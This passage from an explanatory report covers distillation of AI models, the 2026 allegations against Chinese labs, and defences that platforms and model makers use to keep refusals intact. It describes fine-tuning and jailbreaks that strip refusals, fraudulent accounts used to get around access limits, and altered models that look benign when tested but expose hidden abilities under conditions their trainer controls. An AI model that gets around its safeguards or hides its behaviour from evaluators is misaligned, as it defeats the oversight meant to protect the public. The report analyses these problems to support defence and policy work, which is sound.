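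The R1 students are a better test because they began as different models. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* found that, for some prompts, the first sentence of the Llama-based student's reasoning largely determined whether it would refuse, and that the same opening patterns had similar effects in a Qwen-based student. Both students probably learned this behavior from R1.

Distillation can also transfer traits through data that contains no refusals. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. Student models trained only on those numbers sometimes came to prefer cats too, according to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). Researchers call this subliminal learning.

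König and colleagues measured whether weakened refusals spread in the same way. They weakened the refusals of two chat models, had these teachers answer only harmless questions, and trained students from the same starting models on the answers. Control students learned from the unaltered teachers' answers to the same questions. The researchers then gave every model 100 harmful requests and calculated a transfer ratio:

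τ = (student's unsafe rate − control student's unsafe rate) ÷ (weakened teacher's unsafe rate − original teacher's unsafe rate)

For Qwen2.5, the most heavily weakened teacher gave unsafe answers to 92% of the requests, up from 4%. Its student did so for 60%, compared with 6% for the control, so τ was 54/88, or 0.61. With Llama 2, a teacher that answered 45% of the requests unsafely produced a student that did so for only 5%, and substantial transfer began only when the teacher almost never refused. The highest τ for Llama 2 was 0.32, but 19% of that teacher's outputs were garbled, which may have distorted the result.

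Both models were small, and the researchers didn't check whether an unrelated change to the teacher would have had a similar effect. They also trained every student with LoRA adapters, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that subliminal learning depends on that method. But *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) found that larger amounts of a teacher's output can make its hidden traits easier to detect in students, so small experiments might understate the effect.

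Subliminal learning probably matters little to the 2026 dispute over closed models. König and colleagues note that it may fail when teacher and student have fundamentally different base models, as Claude and a Chinese company's model presumably do. A student trained on Claude's coding answers is therefore unlikely to pick up Claude's refusals this way. Its developer would have to add refusals separately, as some developers do. US agencies say Z.ai is one of the companies that distilled American models, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 declined most clearly harmful requests before anyone edited its weights.

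### Published datasets of model outputs

One person can query the teacher and another can train the student. Anyone can save a model's answers and publish them, and whoever downloads the file can train a student on it without an account with the teacher's provider.

Distillation from published datasets was already common in 2023. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless datasets weakened refusals. One of those datasets, Alpaca, consists of answers from an earlier OpenAI model, so that part of their study was in effect a small distillation. The human-written Dolly dataset weakened refusals somewhat less, but the difference is too small to show that model-written answers are worse for safeguards.

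A dataset can include refusals, as Aya's did, or contain none. If the results on subliminal learning hold up, it could also pass on a compromised teacher's weak tendency to refuse to a student built on the same base model, even if a buyer who read every line saw only ordinary answers. König and colleagues therefore recommend testing the student's behaviour as well as inspecting the data.

Some providers welcome this use. DeepSeek's terms for R1 expressly allow others to train models on its output, as 林 (2026) points out in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*. A provider that objects will have difficulty dealing with datasets, because the student's developer never appears in the provider's logs. Martindale (2026) likewise writes in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that direct campaigns may be simple enough to stop, but that it is much harder to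 catch companies buying other people's conversations with a model.

### The allegations of 2026

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with over 13 million attributed to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The main targets were reasoning, coding and software tool use. Anthropic said it had traced the activity with high confidence through network addresses, account data and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

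DeepSeek's share was small, at an alleged 150,000 exchanges, which is less than a fifth of the number of samples it used to train R1's student models. In some of these exchanges, DeepSeek reportedly asked Claude for "censorship-safe" answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic believes the purpose was probably to train DeepSeek's own models to steer away from those subjects. If so, DeepSeek was using distillation to add a restriction it had chosen itself.

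At about the same time, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini models, and OpenAI complained about DeepSeek in a memo to Congress, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks*. In April, the White House alleged in a memo that Chinese campaigns were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts, ASIS International reported.

After Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on July 16, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, alleged that the company had distilled Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers told the *South China Morning Post* that evidence for this was lacking (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether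 Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*).

On September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy.

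The advisory is more specific than the earlier government statements, but its passages on DeepSeek and Moonshot give no evidence for their lists of the models and skills those companies allegedly copied. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled certain models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but their list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic didn't release until September 2025. This discrepancy is a reason to treat the details with caution, though it doesn't refute the main charge.

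Within days, Anthropic alleged in a second report that Moonshot had carried out more than 23 million distillation exchanges through 5,380 fraudulent accounts between May and July 2026, and DeepSeek more than 12.1 million in 14 days of July, according to 金融界's *偷把用户请求转接Claude？* (2026). 林 reports that Anthropic also accused Moonshot of forwarding nearly 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presenting the answers as Kimi's. Forwarding differs from distillation because Claude produces the answer and no student model is involved, but Moonshot allegedly kept at least some of the exchanges for training.

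On September 30, OpenAI linked part of a campaign against its reasoning models to people associated with Moonshot. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI gave no hard evidence for the link.

### The replies

林 reports that Moonshot declined to comment on Anthropic's second report and that DeepSeek did not answer an enquiry sent outside office hours. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to questions about the advisory, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

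China's Ministry of Commerce replied to the Kimi K3 accusations in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. It said that the US had no actual evidence and was applying a double standard, since many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also argued that Chinese models had appeared too soon after the American ones for distillation to explain them. After the September advisory, the foreign ministry spoke of "unfounded accusations or smears". Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the commerce ministry called distillation a neutral and common technique and promised countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies.

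The ministry is right that distillation is common on both sides. Thinking Machines used output from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to train Inkling, and Anthropic's head of threat research, Jacob Klein, told Bloomberg that Anthropic distils its own models. But American companies object mainly to the fraudulent accounts and to competitors using their models without permission, and describing distillation as a neutral technique doesn't address either complaint. Thinking Machines could download Kimi K2.5, whereas Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China.

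The argument about timing is weaker than it looks because, if Anthropic's account of MiniMax is accurate, a distiller with a working system can start collecting a new model's answers within a day. The objection about evidence is stronger, because the accusers hold most of the records that would settle the matter, and outsiders have seen only summaries.

### Evading access limits and building a student without safeguards

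"Circumvention" has two meanings in this dispute. One is evading the limits on who may use the teacher. Anthropic offers no commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, and says laboratories "circumvent" this by going through resellers that operate large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. The provider is the injured party, and its account records are the best evidence. The evasion is complete once the outsider gets access, even if no one trains a student.

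The other is producing a student that has the teacher's abilities but never had its safeguards. This removes nothing from the teacher. The possible victims are the people someone might harm with the student, and testing the student is the way to find out whether it has the abilities without the safeguards.

Evading access limits and losing safeguards can each happen without the other. If the agencies are right about Z.ai, it evaded access limits and still released a model that refuses some requests. The advisory also lists gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, among the models Moonshot distilled. Using it required no evasion, whether or not the resulting student model kept its safeguards. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot forwarded customers' requests to Claude, which would have evaded the access limits, but Claude could still refuse the requests.

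The White House memo also alleges that distillers used jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what it was trained to refuse. If so, the distillers bypassed some of the teacher's refusals as well as the limits on access, though the refusals were bypassed only in the exchanges where jailbreaks were used.

Anthropic's security argument relies on the second problem, but the evidence it published in February concerns the first. It wrote that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards" and are unlikely to keep those of the American originals, but its post includes no tests of any student model. The studies of R1's students make the claim plausible when a developer does nothing further after distillation, but they don't support it as a general rule. R1's students also learned from DeepSeek's own model, so evading access limits can't have made them less safe.

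### Countermeasures and their costs

Providers' first defence is to detect distillers. Tens of thousands of near-identical requests for help with data analysis from hundreds of coordinated accounts look suspicious, even though a single such request looks innocent. Anthropic says it has built classifiers for such patterns and shares what it finds with other laboratories, cloud companies and the authorities. The US agencies advise watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions with unusually heavy use.

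Some honest customers look like distillers. In a hypothetical case, 100 of a provider's 100,000 accounts belong to distillers, and a detector catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 0.5% of the rest. It flags 95 distillers and about 500 honest customers, so roughly five out of six flagged accounts belong to honest customers. The harm to them depends on how the provider responds. A request for identification is a nuisance, while closing an account could stop a small company's product from working.

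Stricter checks on new customers also burden some honest users more than others. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because fraudsters exploited those routes most often. Many of the honest people who use them have the least time and money for paperwork, and models already refuse too many legitimate requests from security researchers.

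A provider can also make its answers less useful for training. The mildest way is to withhold the model's probabilities, but this also hinders honest researchers. Zhang and colleagues, who were trying to make open models safer, could not test distillation from probabilities on o1-mini because its probabilities were withheld. The agencies go further and recommend that companies "subtly alter" their responses to suspected distillers. A wrongly suspected customer would then pay for worse answers and not know to complain. Anthropic says it is developing measures that reduce the value of outputs for illicit distillation "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers", but its account of them includes no error rates or quality measurements.

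It is also unclear how well altered answers would work. According to the agencies, the Chinese companies already run quality checks designed to detect such countermeasures, and switch to another route when a provider blocks one. Honest customers probably have no similar checks, so they may end up using the altered answers instead.

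## What training platforms can check and which safeguards last

The provider of a closed model has to detect distillation from its records of accounts and requests. A training platform has more evidence, because customers upload their examples and the platform trains the model on its own machines. The security firm in the Tinker example is still hard for any such platform to judge, because a firm that wants help taking malicious software apart looks a lot like someone who wants to build it.

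### From sign-up to export

A platform can identify its customers before training starts. Thinking Machines requires accurate and up-to-date account information, and may suspend an account immediately if it reasonably determines that the customer's use is a security risk or could be fraudulent. Knowing who the customer is lets a platform connect a suspicious job with earlier ones and keep out people it has banned. But it doesn't reveal what a customer with a clean record intends to do, and the distillers of 2026 allegedly opened thousands of fraudulent accounts.

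If OpenAI sees suspicious activity in biology or chemistry, it may block one end user's "safety identifier", a code that the customer's software attaches to that user's requests, according to its *Safety checks* guide. After repeated violations, the customer's whole organisation can lose access. OpenAI has also narrowed its range of fine-tuning customers as it gradually closes the service. Since July 2, 2026, it has accepted training jobs only from organisations that had used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, so every remaining customer has a history that the company can check.

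The platform can then screen the uploaded data. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes an automatic screen for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If the screen finds such content above a set severity, the job fails, and Microsoft tells the customer which categories caused the failure and doesn't charge for the job. None of the four categories is specifically about malware or weapons, so the security firm's data might pass because the screen isn't looking for anything in it. (The guide dates from the time of GPT-4o, and Microsoft may check for more now.)

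Screening training examples one at a time cannot catch every harmful fine-tuning job. Stanford HAI reported in January 2024 that examples that moderation tools did not flag could still weaken a model's refusals.

The subject of the training data also doesn't reliably predict which refusals will weaken. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a coding model separately on three sets of 300 harmful examples, two about code and one general. The general set most weakened the model's refusals of requests for malicious code. A platform therefore has to test a fine-tuned model's refusals broadly, whatever the customer's data were about.

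During training, the platform can monitor the loss and the weights, and it could pause the job to ask the partly trained model test questions. The loss alone doesn't show whether a job is harmful, because it measures only how well the model fits the examples, and a model can fit a harmful job's examples as well as a harmless job's. Microsoft's guide describes safety checks before and after training, and OpenAI's describes one afterwards, but neither mentions a check during training. OpenAI saves a full copy of the model after each pass through the data and keeps the last three, so it could test those. On Tinker, customers write the training procedure themselves and may supply the data in pieces as the job runs, so there may be no complete dataset to screen beforehand.

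After training, the platform can test the model. According to its *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, OpenAI tests every fine-tuned model in 13 categories, including hate, instructions for self-harm and advice on committing illicit acts. Each category has a threshold, and if too many test answers fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which categories were responsible. Microsoft simulates a conversation with the model and looks for the same four kinds of content that it looks for in the training data. Customers can't change Microsoft's thresholds.

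This check is the most likely to detect accidental damage. When a customer trains a model on harmless instructions and it loses some refusals as a side effect, as in the 2023 experiments, a screen of the data has nothing to find, but the test may reveal the weakened refusals.

But a test can find only the behaviour its questions bring out. The model trained on insecure code in *Emergent Misalignment* might well pass, because it still refused most harmful requests. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that a deliberately altered model can seem benign in evaluation and reveal dangerous abilities only under conditions known to whoever trained it.

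Microsoft keeps only the result of whether a model is deployable and doesn't store training data for these evaluations. This protects the customer's confidentiality but leaves less evidence for anyone who later wants to know why a model failed or whether it should have failed.

A platform that also hosts the finished model can filter prompts and answers, as Microsoft's cloud does. Filters have an advantage over every earlier check because they act on what people ask the model to do. They are weaker at judging purpose, since an analyst and an attacker may send the same request about the same malware. Under Microsoft's *default safety policies*, customers can reconfigure the filters but not the thresholds in Microsoft's test of the finished model, so a customer that loosens its filters depends more on that test.

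A platform's last chance to check a model is when the customer asks for the weights. Thinking Machines lets Tinker customers download what they train, and could presumably require a safety test first. Customers normally have 30 days after a contract ends to retrieve what they have stored, but Thinking Machines doesn't promise this to a customer whose contract it ended for a breach. It can therefore withhold any model that customer hasn't yet downloaded.

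### When most flagged jobs are honest

Screening training jobs has the same problem as detecting distillers. If malicious jobs are rare, even an accurate screen produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a platform receives 10,000 training jobs, of which 50 are malicious, and its screen catches 90% of the malicious jobs and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The screen would flag 45 malicious jobs and 199 harmless ones.

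| Invented numbers | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious jobs | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Honest jobs | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| All jobs | 244 | 9,756 | 10,000 |

The screen flags 244 jobs, and only 45 of them, or 18%, are malicious. The same result follows from Bayes' rule, with 0.5% as the share of jobs that are malicious:

P(malicious | flagged) = (0.90 × 0.005) ÷ (0.90 × 0.005 + 0.02 × 0.995) ≈ 0.18

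Catching more of the malicious jobs hardly changes this. A screen that caught all 50 would flag 249 jobs, and 20% of those would be malicious. Cutting the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% helps far more. The screen would then flag about 20 honest jobs along with the 45 malicious ones, so 69% of the flagged jobs would be malicious. This share also depends heavily on how many of the submitted jobs are malicious. If 500 were malicious instead of 50, about 70% of the jobs flagged by the original screen would be malicious.

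A platform that automatically rejects every flagged job would turn away 199 honest customers to stop 45 malicious ones, and five malicious jobs would still get through. The screen looks much more useful if staff review the flagged jobs instead, because they would have to check only 244 of the 10,000 files, and those 244 probably include nine-tenths of the malicious ones.

Testing the finished model as well could also help. If that test had the same error rates as the data screen and its mistakes were unrelated, about 40 malicious jobs and only four honest ones would fail both. But the mistakes are probably related, because whatever makes an honest customer's data look suspicious is likely to make the finished model look suspicious too. A company training a model to recognise hate speech, for example, has to upload hate speech, and the security firm has to upload malicious software.

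Some false alarms have no such explanation. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reported that a version of GPT-4.1 mini trained to turn questions about data into analysis plans had failed OpenAI's safety test. The customer then repeated an earlier job whose model had passed, using the same data and settings, and the new model also failed. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again. This is only one customer's account, but it suggests that the test had changed rather than the model, and that the customer could find this out only by asking.

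### Protecting refusals on every job

A platform doesn't have to identify malicious customers if it protects the model's refusals in every job it runs. Ordinary fine-tuning does nothing to preserve refusals, but the platform controls the training calculation and can add this protection to it.

Tian and colleagues did this with a method they call SafeHold. The provider picks eight harmful requests in advance and uses the same ones for every customer. While the model trains on the customer's data, the training program also penalises it for moving away from the original model's probabilities for the first token of its reply to each of these requests, and trains it to give a complete refusal.

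The second part addresses a problem the researchers found in damaged models. After harmful fine-tuning, models that started to refuse often went on to produce harmful content, whereas the shallow account of safety training suggests that they would usually continue refusing. The researchers took 32 requests for which one damaged model still had at least a 90% probability of opening with a refusal. In 22 cases, it began to refuse and then produced harmful content, so protecting only the first few words would not have been enough for that model.

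The models also still represented harmful and harmless requests differently. A simple classifier could separate the two from the internal activations of three damaged models almost as well as before, even though the models complied with 97% to 98% of the harmful requests in one test. This fits the earlier evidence that models recognise harm separately from refusing it. It may also explain why eight examples are enough to preserve the refusals, since the training only has to maintain the link between an existing representation of harm and refusal.

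SafeHold lowered the average attack success rate, the share of harmful requests a model complied with, by 72 percentage points compared with undefended training on the same harmful data. The protected models refused only 2.7% of harmless requests on a test of over-refusal. They also scored about ten points higher on a programming test than the undefended models, but this doesn't mean that the defence improves programming in general, because training on harmful data may have made the undefended models worse at it.

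A platform can also repair the model after the customer finishes training it. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, found that further training on a single example, a harmful request paired with a refusal, was enough to do this. They searched 256 candidates for the example that would best restore the original refusals without disturbing what the customer had taught the model.

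| Share of harmful requests answered | Original | After 100 harmful examples | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

All three repaired models answered fewer harmful requests than the originals had. The repair also worked when harmless training had weakened a model's safeguards by accident. Training Llama 3.1 to write database queries raised the rate at which it answered harmful requests from 1.5% to 18.5%. The repair brought that rate to zero, while the model's score on the database task stayed at 98.3%. The same kind of training raised GPT-4.1's rate from 0% to 12.4%, and the repair returned it to 0%. The researchers could train GPT-4.1 only through OpenAI's service, so they used ten examples for that repair, the fewest OpenAI accepts.

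Zhang and colleagues explain this by comparing the changes that harmful training and safety training would each make to the model's weights. The safety changes are concentrated in a few of the billions of possible directions, and those directions are nearly opposite to the harmful ones. A small change to the weights along those few directions can therefore undo much of the damage.

These results seem very encouraging for platforms that host the models they train. A provider could repair each customer's model with a minute or two of computing, without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. However, a repaired model that refused too readily would also do well on this measure. Scores on ordinary tasks held up after repair, but those tasks contain few requests that resemble harmful ones. The security firm would probably notice excessive refusals before a customer writing database queries did. Refusals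 that one example can restore are also presumably no harder to remove again than they were the first time. Repair works when the platform is the last to train the model, but a customer who has exported the weights can always train them again.

### Training against simulated tampering

The maker of an open-weight model can't repair it after release, so any lasting protection has to be in the weights already. One approach is to train the model to withstand simulated tampering.

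Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, give the general form of this method. The defender looks for weights θ that minimise

L(θ) + λ R(θ′), where θ′ = SimAttack(θ; D)

L(θ) is the usual training loss, which keeps the model useful and inclined to refuse harmful requests. SimAttack is a short run of fine-tuning that starts from θ and trains on a set of harmful examples D, and θ′ is the resulting model. R is a penalty that is large when the simulated attack has succeeded, and λ sets how much that penalty counts. Researchers call this a two-level objective because one training process sits inside another. The simulated attacker trains the model to comply with harmful requests, and the defender adjusts the starting weights so that this training works poorly. The defender repeats this process many times.

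The choice of R determines what "badly" means. In one family of defences, R penalises any progress the simulated attacker makes, so the model stays bad at producing harmful answers. In another, R penalises the attacked model for remaining useful, so anyone who trains away its refusals ends up with a model that can't do ordinary work either. Zloczower and colleagues call the second strategy self-destruction.

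Two methods published in 2024 attracted most of the early interest. TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), by Tamirisa and colleagues, used the two-level objective with a simulated multi-step attack. RepNoise, by Rosati and colleagues, pushed the model's internal activations on harmful material toward random noise so that later training would have little to build on, and it did not simulate an attacker. Another group soon showed that plausible changes in how researchers ran the tests could overturn the original conclusions about both methods.

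Zloczower and colleagues asked what would happen if the tests were run properly and the attacker kept training. Before releasing a model, the defender has to choose how long the simulated attack lasts. The attacker decides how long to train after seeing the released weights, so the defender can't win by simulating a longer attack.

The researchers surveyed 15 defences and built six of them into four open-weight models with seven or eight billion weights each. They trained every defended model on harmful examples at three speeds, which made 72 runs, and did the same to undefended copies. At 21 points in each run, they scored the usefulness of the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 and tested it on general knowledge and reasoning questions.

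All 72 defended models were more harmful at the end of training than at release, by 0.37 on average. On Llama 3.1 at the highest speed, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one at 0.528, so by then the defences made practically no difference. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over about the same stretch of training as in the undefended model.

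The figure of 72 out of 72 is less decisive than it sounds, because it counts any increase and the smallest was only 0.022. One defence, VAA, kept the harmfulness of a model named Zephyr below 0.07 throughout. But even before any attack, the defended Zephyr answered only 43% of the general questions correctly, compared with 66% for the undefended version. With VAA on Qwen3, harmfulness rose to 0.36 and then fell to 0.24, while the score on general questions dropped from 46% to 26%, roughly what guessing would score on four-option questions. An attacker would have little use for that model. Self-destruction defences are meant to produce this kind of result, but VAA isn't one of them. CTRAP is, and with it Zephyr lost only seven points of general ability while its harmfulness rose from 0.03 to 0.52.

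The study tested neither TAR nor any defence that, like RepNoise, tries to remove harmful information from the activations. It also used only one set of harmful examples and ran each combination once. These limits restrict how far its results generalise. Still, most of the defences failed against an attacker who had patience but no special skill or knowledge of the defence, and a more capable attacker would probably do at least as well. For now, simulated tampering seems to delay attackers, but the delay is probably worth little when the extra training costs so much less than building a model.

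### Leaving dangerous material out

Refusal training teaches a model not to use an ability it has, so anyone who removes the refusals can use that ability immediately. If the developer keeps the relevant material out of the original training data, the ability may never form, and an attacker would then have to teach it from scratch.

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. They also resisted attempts to train the missing knowledge back in for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood. An attacker would have to find or write that much text, whereas a few dozen examples may be enough to remove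 a model's refusals.

The filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool would. This is a serious weakness because models now routinely work with web browsers. A browser had already helped the modified gpt-oss on biology tests, and it might help a filtered model recover much of what filtering had removed. Filtering seems most promising against dangers that depend on specific, hard-to-find facts and least promising against those that depend on general skill.

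Moonshot AI's attempt to limit hacking ability in a large commercial model is a harder test of filtering training data, because hacking relies mostly on general skills. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026, and released the weights in early November. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and from the practice environments where the model learned by trial and error, while trying to preserve the model's general coding ability. Moonshot said it did not want an open release to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

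*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives results from Moonshot's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Moonshot's comparison is unusually informative because the company also trained a version without the cuts and published its score, which isolates their effect from everything else that changed. The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but they removed only about a sixth of the 57 points the new model would otherwise have gained over Kimi K3. A model's ability to exploit software evidently comes mostly from its general skill with software.

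Moonshot may also have started filtering too late. K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with a great deal of further training, and if the company filtered only the new data, the model kept whatever K3 had already learned about hacking, whereas the models in *Deep Ignorance* were never trained on the filtered material. The scores also don't show how much fine-tuning would restore the missing skill, though a gap of less than ten points leaves little to restore.

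The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the released model on three new simulated computer networks with stronger defences than its earlier ones. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, December 2026) found that the model performed about as well as a closed Anthropic model from June, which no open-weight model had done before. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network. AISI judged that open models still trailed closed ones on cyber tasks by roughly the four to seven months it had estimated in July. Moonshot met its stated aim of not pushing the frontier forward, since stronger closed models already existed and DeepSeek's open model scored higher on Moonshot's test. However, the removal did not keep a dangerous level of skill out of public hands.

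The removal also disadvantages honest users. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. A security firm that built on K3.1 Pro would start with a slightly weaker model. Both the firm and an attacker could try to train the missing skill back in with their own examples.

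## What licences and terms of service forbid

Anyone who has a model's weights can train its refusals away with enough effort, so the maker of an open-weight model has to rely partly on its licence terms. Makers of closed models set similar terms, mostly to back up safeguards they also control technically.

In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) compared the policies of 30 developers, including Google, Amazon and Together AI, as of April 2024. He counted 127 different forbidden uses. Most were kinds of content or conduct. Disinformation and harassment were each explicitly banned by 26 of the policies, but only seven mentioned weapons.

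A clause about safeguards instead forbids people to remove or evade whatever prevents the harmful use, so someone can breach it before the model has produced anything harmful. These clauses vary widely, among other things in which safeguards they protect and whether the person must have intended to remove them.

### Llama 4 and Inkling

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) forbids any action "to intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures". It also forbids switching on functions that Meta has disabled. The policy doesn't define "safety measures", but the term very probably covers trained refusals.

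The clause requires intent but no harmful purpose, so a novelist who removes Llama 4's refusals so that it can write a more convincing villain seems to breach it. The novelist could object that the clause is one of eight items under the words "Violate the law or others' rights", and that removing the refusals broke no law and violated no one's rights. But the clause would add almost nothing if it covered only circumvention that was already unlawful, so Meta probably meant it to apply more widely.

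Thinking Machines' clause for Inkling is less clear. Its model policy tells users not to attempt to "circumvent, disable, or remove measures" in the model or in any system built with it, or to use the model or develop services, "to engage in conduct or generate or manipulate content prohibited by" the policy. The final phrase, about prohibited conduct and content, could apply to removing the measures as well, or only to using the model and developing services.

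Inkling's policy restricts both using the model and removing its safeguards. The ban on use must cover only prohibited purposes, because otherwise the policy would forbid all use of the model. It is less clear whether the ban on removing safeguards is limited in the same way. If it is, users may remove Inkling's refusals as long as they aren't trying to do something else that the policy prohibits. If it isn't, they may not remove them for any reason.

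The punctuation favours the narrower ban. A comma separates the closing words from B, and lawyers often take such a comma as a sign that the words apply to everything before it. The word "measures" also favours the narrower ban, because Thinking Machines doesn't specify what the measures are for. Without the closing words, the ban could cover removing almost any feature.

The main argument for the broader ban is that the narrower one adds little, since the rest of the policy already prohibits the conduct in C. But the narrower ban would still cover someone who removed the refusals in order to build a weapon but never asked the model for help. B combined with C repeats the rest of the policy anyway, so repetition is weak evidence of what the drafters meant. The narrower ban seems somewhat more likely, but a careful customer would ask the company before relying on that reading.

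Even the policy's narrower ban, on using Inkling to create "cyberweapons or malicious code", makes no exception for defensive work. A security firm that removed Inkling's refusals so that its analysts could write test exploits might therefore be in breach. Analysing malicious software that someone else wrote is less clearly a breach.

Both policies apply to anyone who uses the model, and both forbid helping others break the rules. Meta forbids facilitating circumvention, and Thinking Machines' users may not "assist, permit, or enable" a third party to do what the policy forbids. Someone who publishes tools or instructions for removing refusals could breach Meta's policy without having a harmful use in mind. Thinking Machines also forbids circumventing safeguards in systems that other companies build with Inkling, so disabling a hosting company's filter might breach both that policy and the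 host's terms.

Accidental damage to refusals, as in the 2023 experiments with harmless data, shouldn't breach either clause. Meta's requires intent, and the word "attempts" in the other implies it. But if a company tests its fine-tuned model and discovers the damage, Meta requires it to disclose "any known dangers" of its system to end users, and Thinking Machines requires it to disclose known material risks.

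Neither policy names a penalty. Meta gives an address for reporting violations, and Thinking Machines gives one for reporting incidents.

### Tinker and the closed services

Thinking Machines' service terms for Tinker mainly protect the platform. Customers may not bypass measures that restrict access to the service or enforce limits on its use. This rule would cover account bans and rate limits, and perhaps an automatic screen of training data if the company ran one. It doesn't naturally cover the refusals in Kimi K2. Moonshot put those in the model, and they limit what it answers rather than who can use Tinker.

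Tinker's terms protect the safeguards on other makers' models mostly by requiring customers to follow the terms of every model they use. A customer who breaks a model's terms also breaks Tinker's, but this only helps if the model's terms protect its safeguards. Tinker also bans any use that may be "harmful or objectionable" in its sole discretion, so it could probably suspend a customer who had trained away a model's refusals even if the model's maker had no objection.

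The agreement gives Thinking Machines the right to monitor customers but doesn't require it to, so the contract allows the company to wait until someone complains. The agreement also gives no rights to outsiders such as Moonshot.

If the company finds a breach, it can suspend the customer immediately. Either side can also end the contract at any time on written notice. Customers must indemnify the company for claims arising from their fine-tuning, which means paying its losses and legal costs. The contract limits most liability to $100 or a year's fees, whichever is larger, but not the customer's indemnity. The indemnity could cost a small customer much more than losing the account.

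OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms protect their models' safeguards directly. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version that took effect on November 20, forbid using its services for "circumventing our safeguards". The ban has no wording about intent or harmful purpose. A separate item forbids "unsolicited safety testing", so a researcher who tests a model's refusals without an invitation may be in breach even with good motives. OpenAI can approve exceptions case by case. Customers who break the rules may lose access or face other penalties, and they can appeal.

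OpenAI's Services Agreement, its main contract with business customers, contains a similar ban. The May 2025 version forbade customers to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". A newer version took effect on January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. The *Business Terms*, which the Services Agreement replaced, already banned the development of competing models but didn't mention safety mitigations. They did, however, incorporate OpenAI's separate usage policies.

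None of these bans mentions fine-tuning. Deliberately using OpenAI's own service to train away a model's refusals very probably counts as circumvention, but a customer who weakens them by accident while training on harmless data has hardly circumvented anything.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users to "intentionally bypass or interfere with" its products' guardrails without prior authorisation, for example by jailbreaking. The company may warn users who breach the policy, slow or limit their access, or suspend or end it. A security firm whose legitimate work is obstructed by the safeguards can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program to have them adjusted, which would avoid the question of circumvention.

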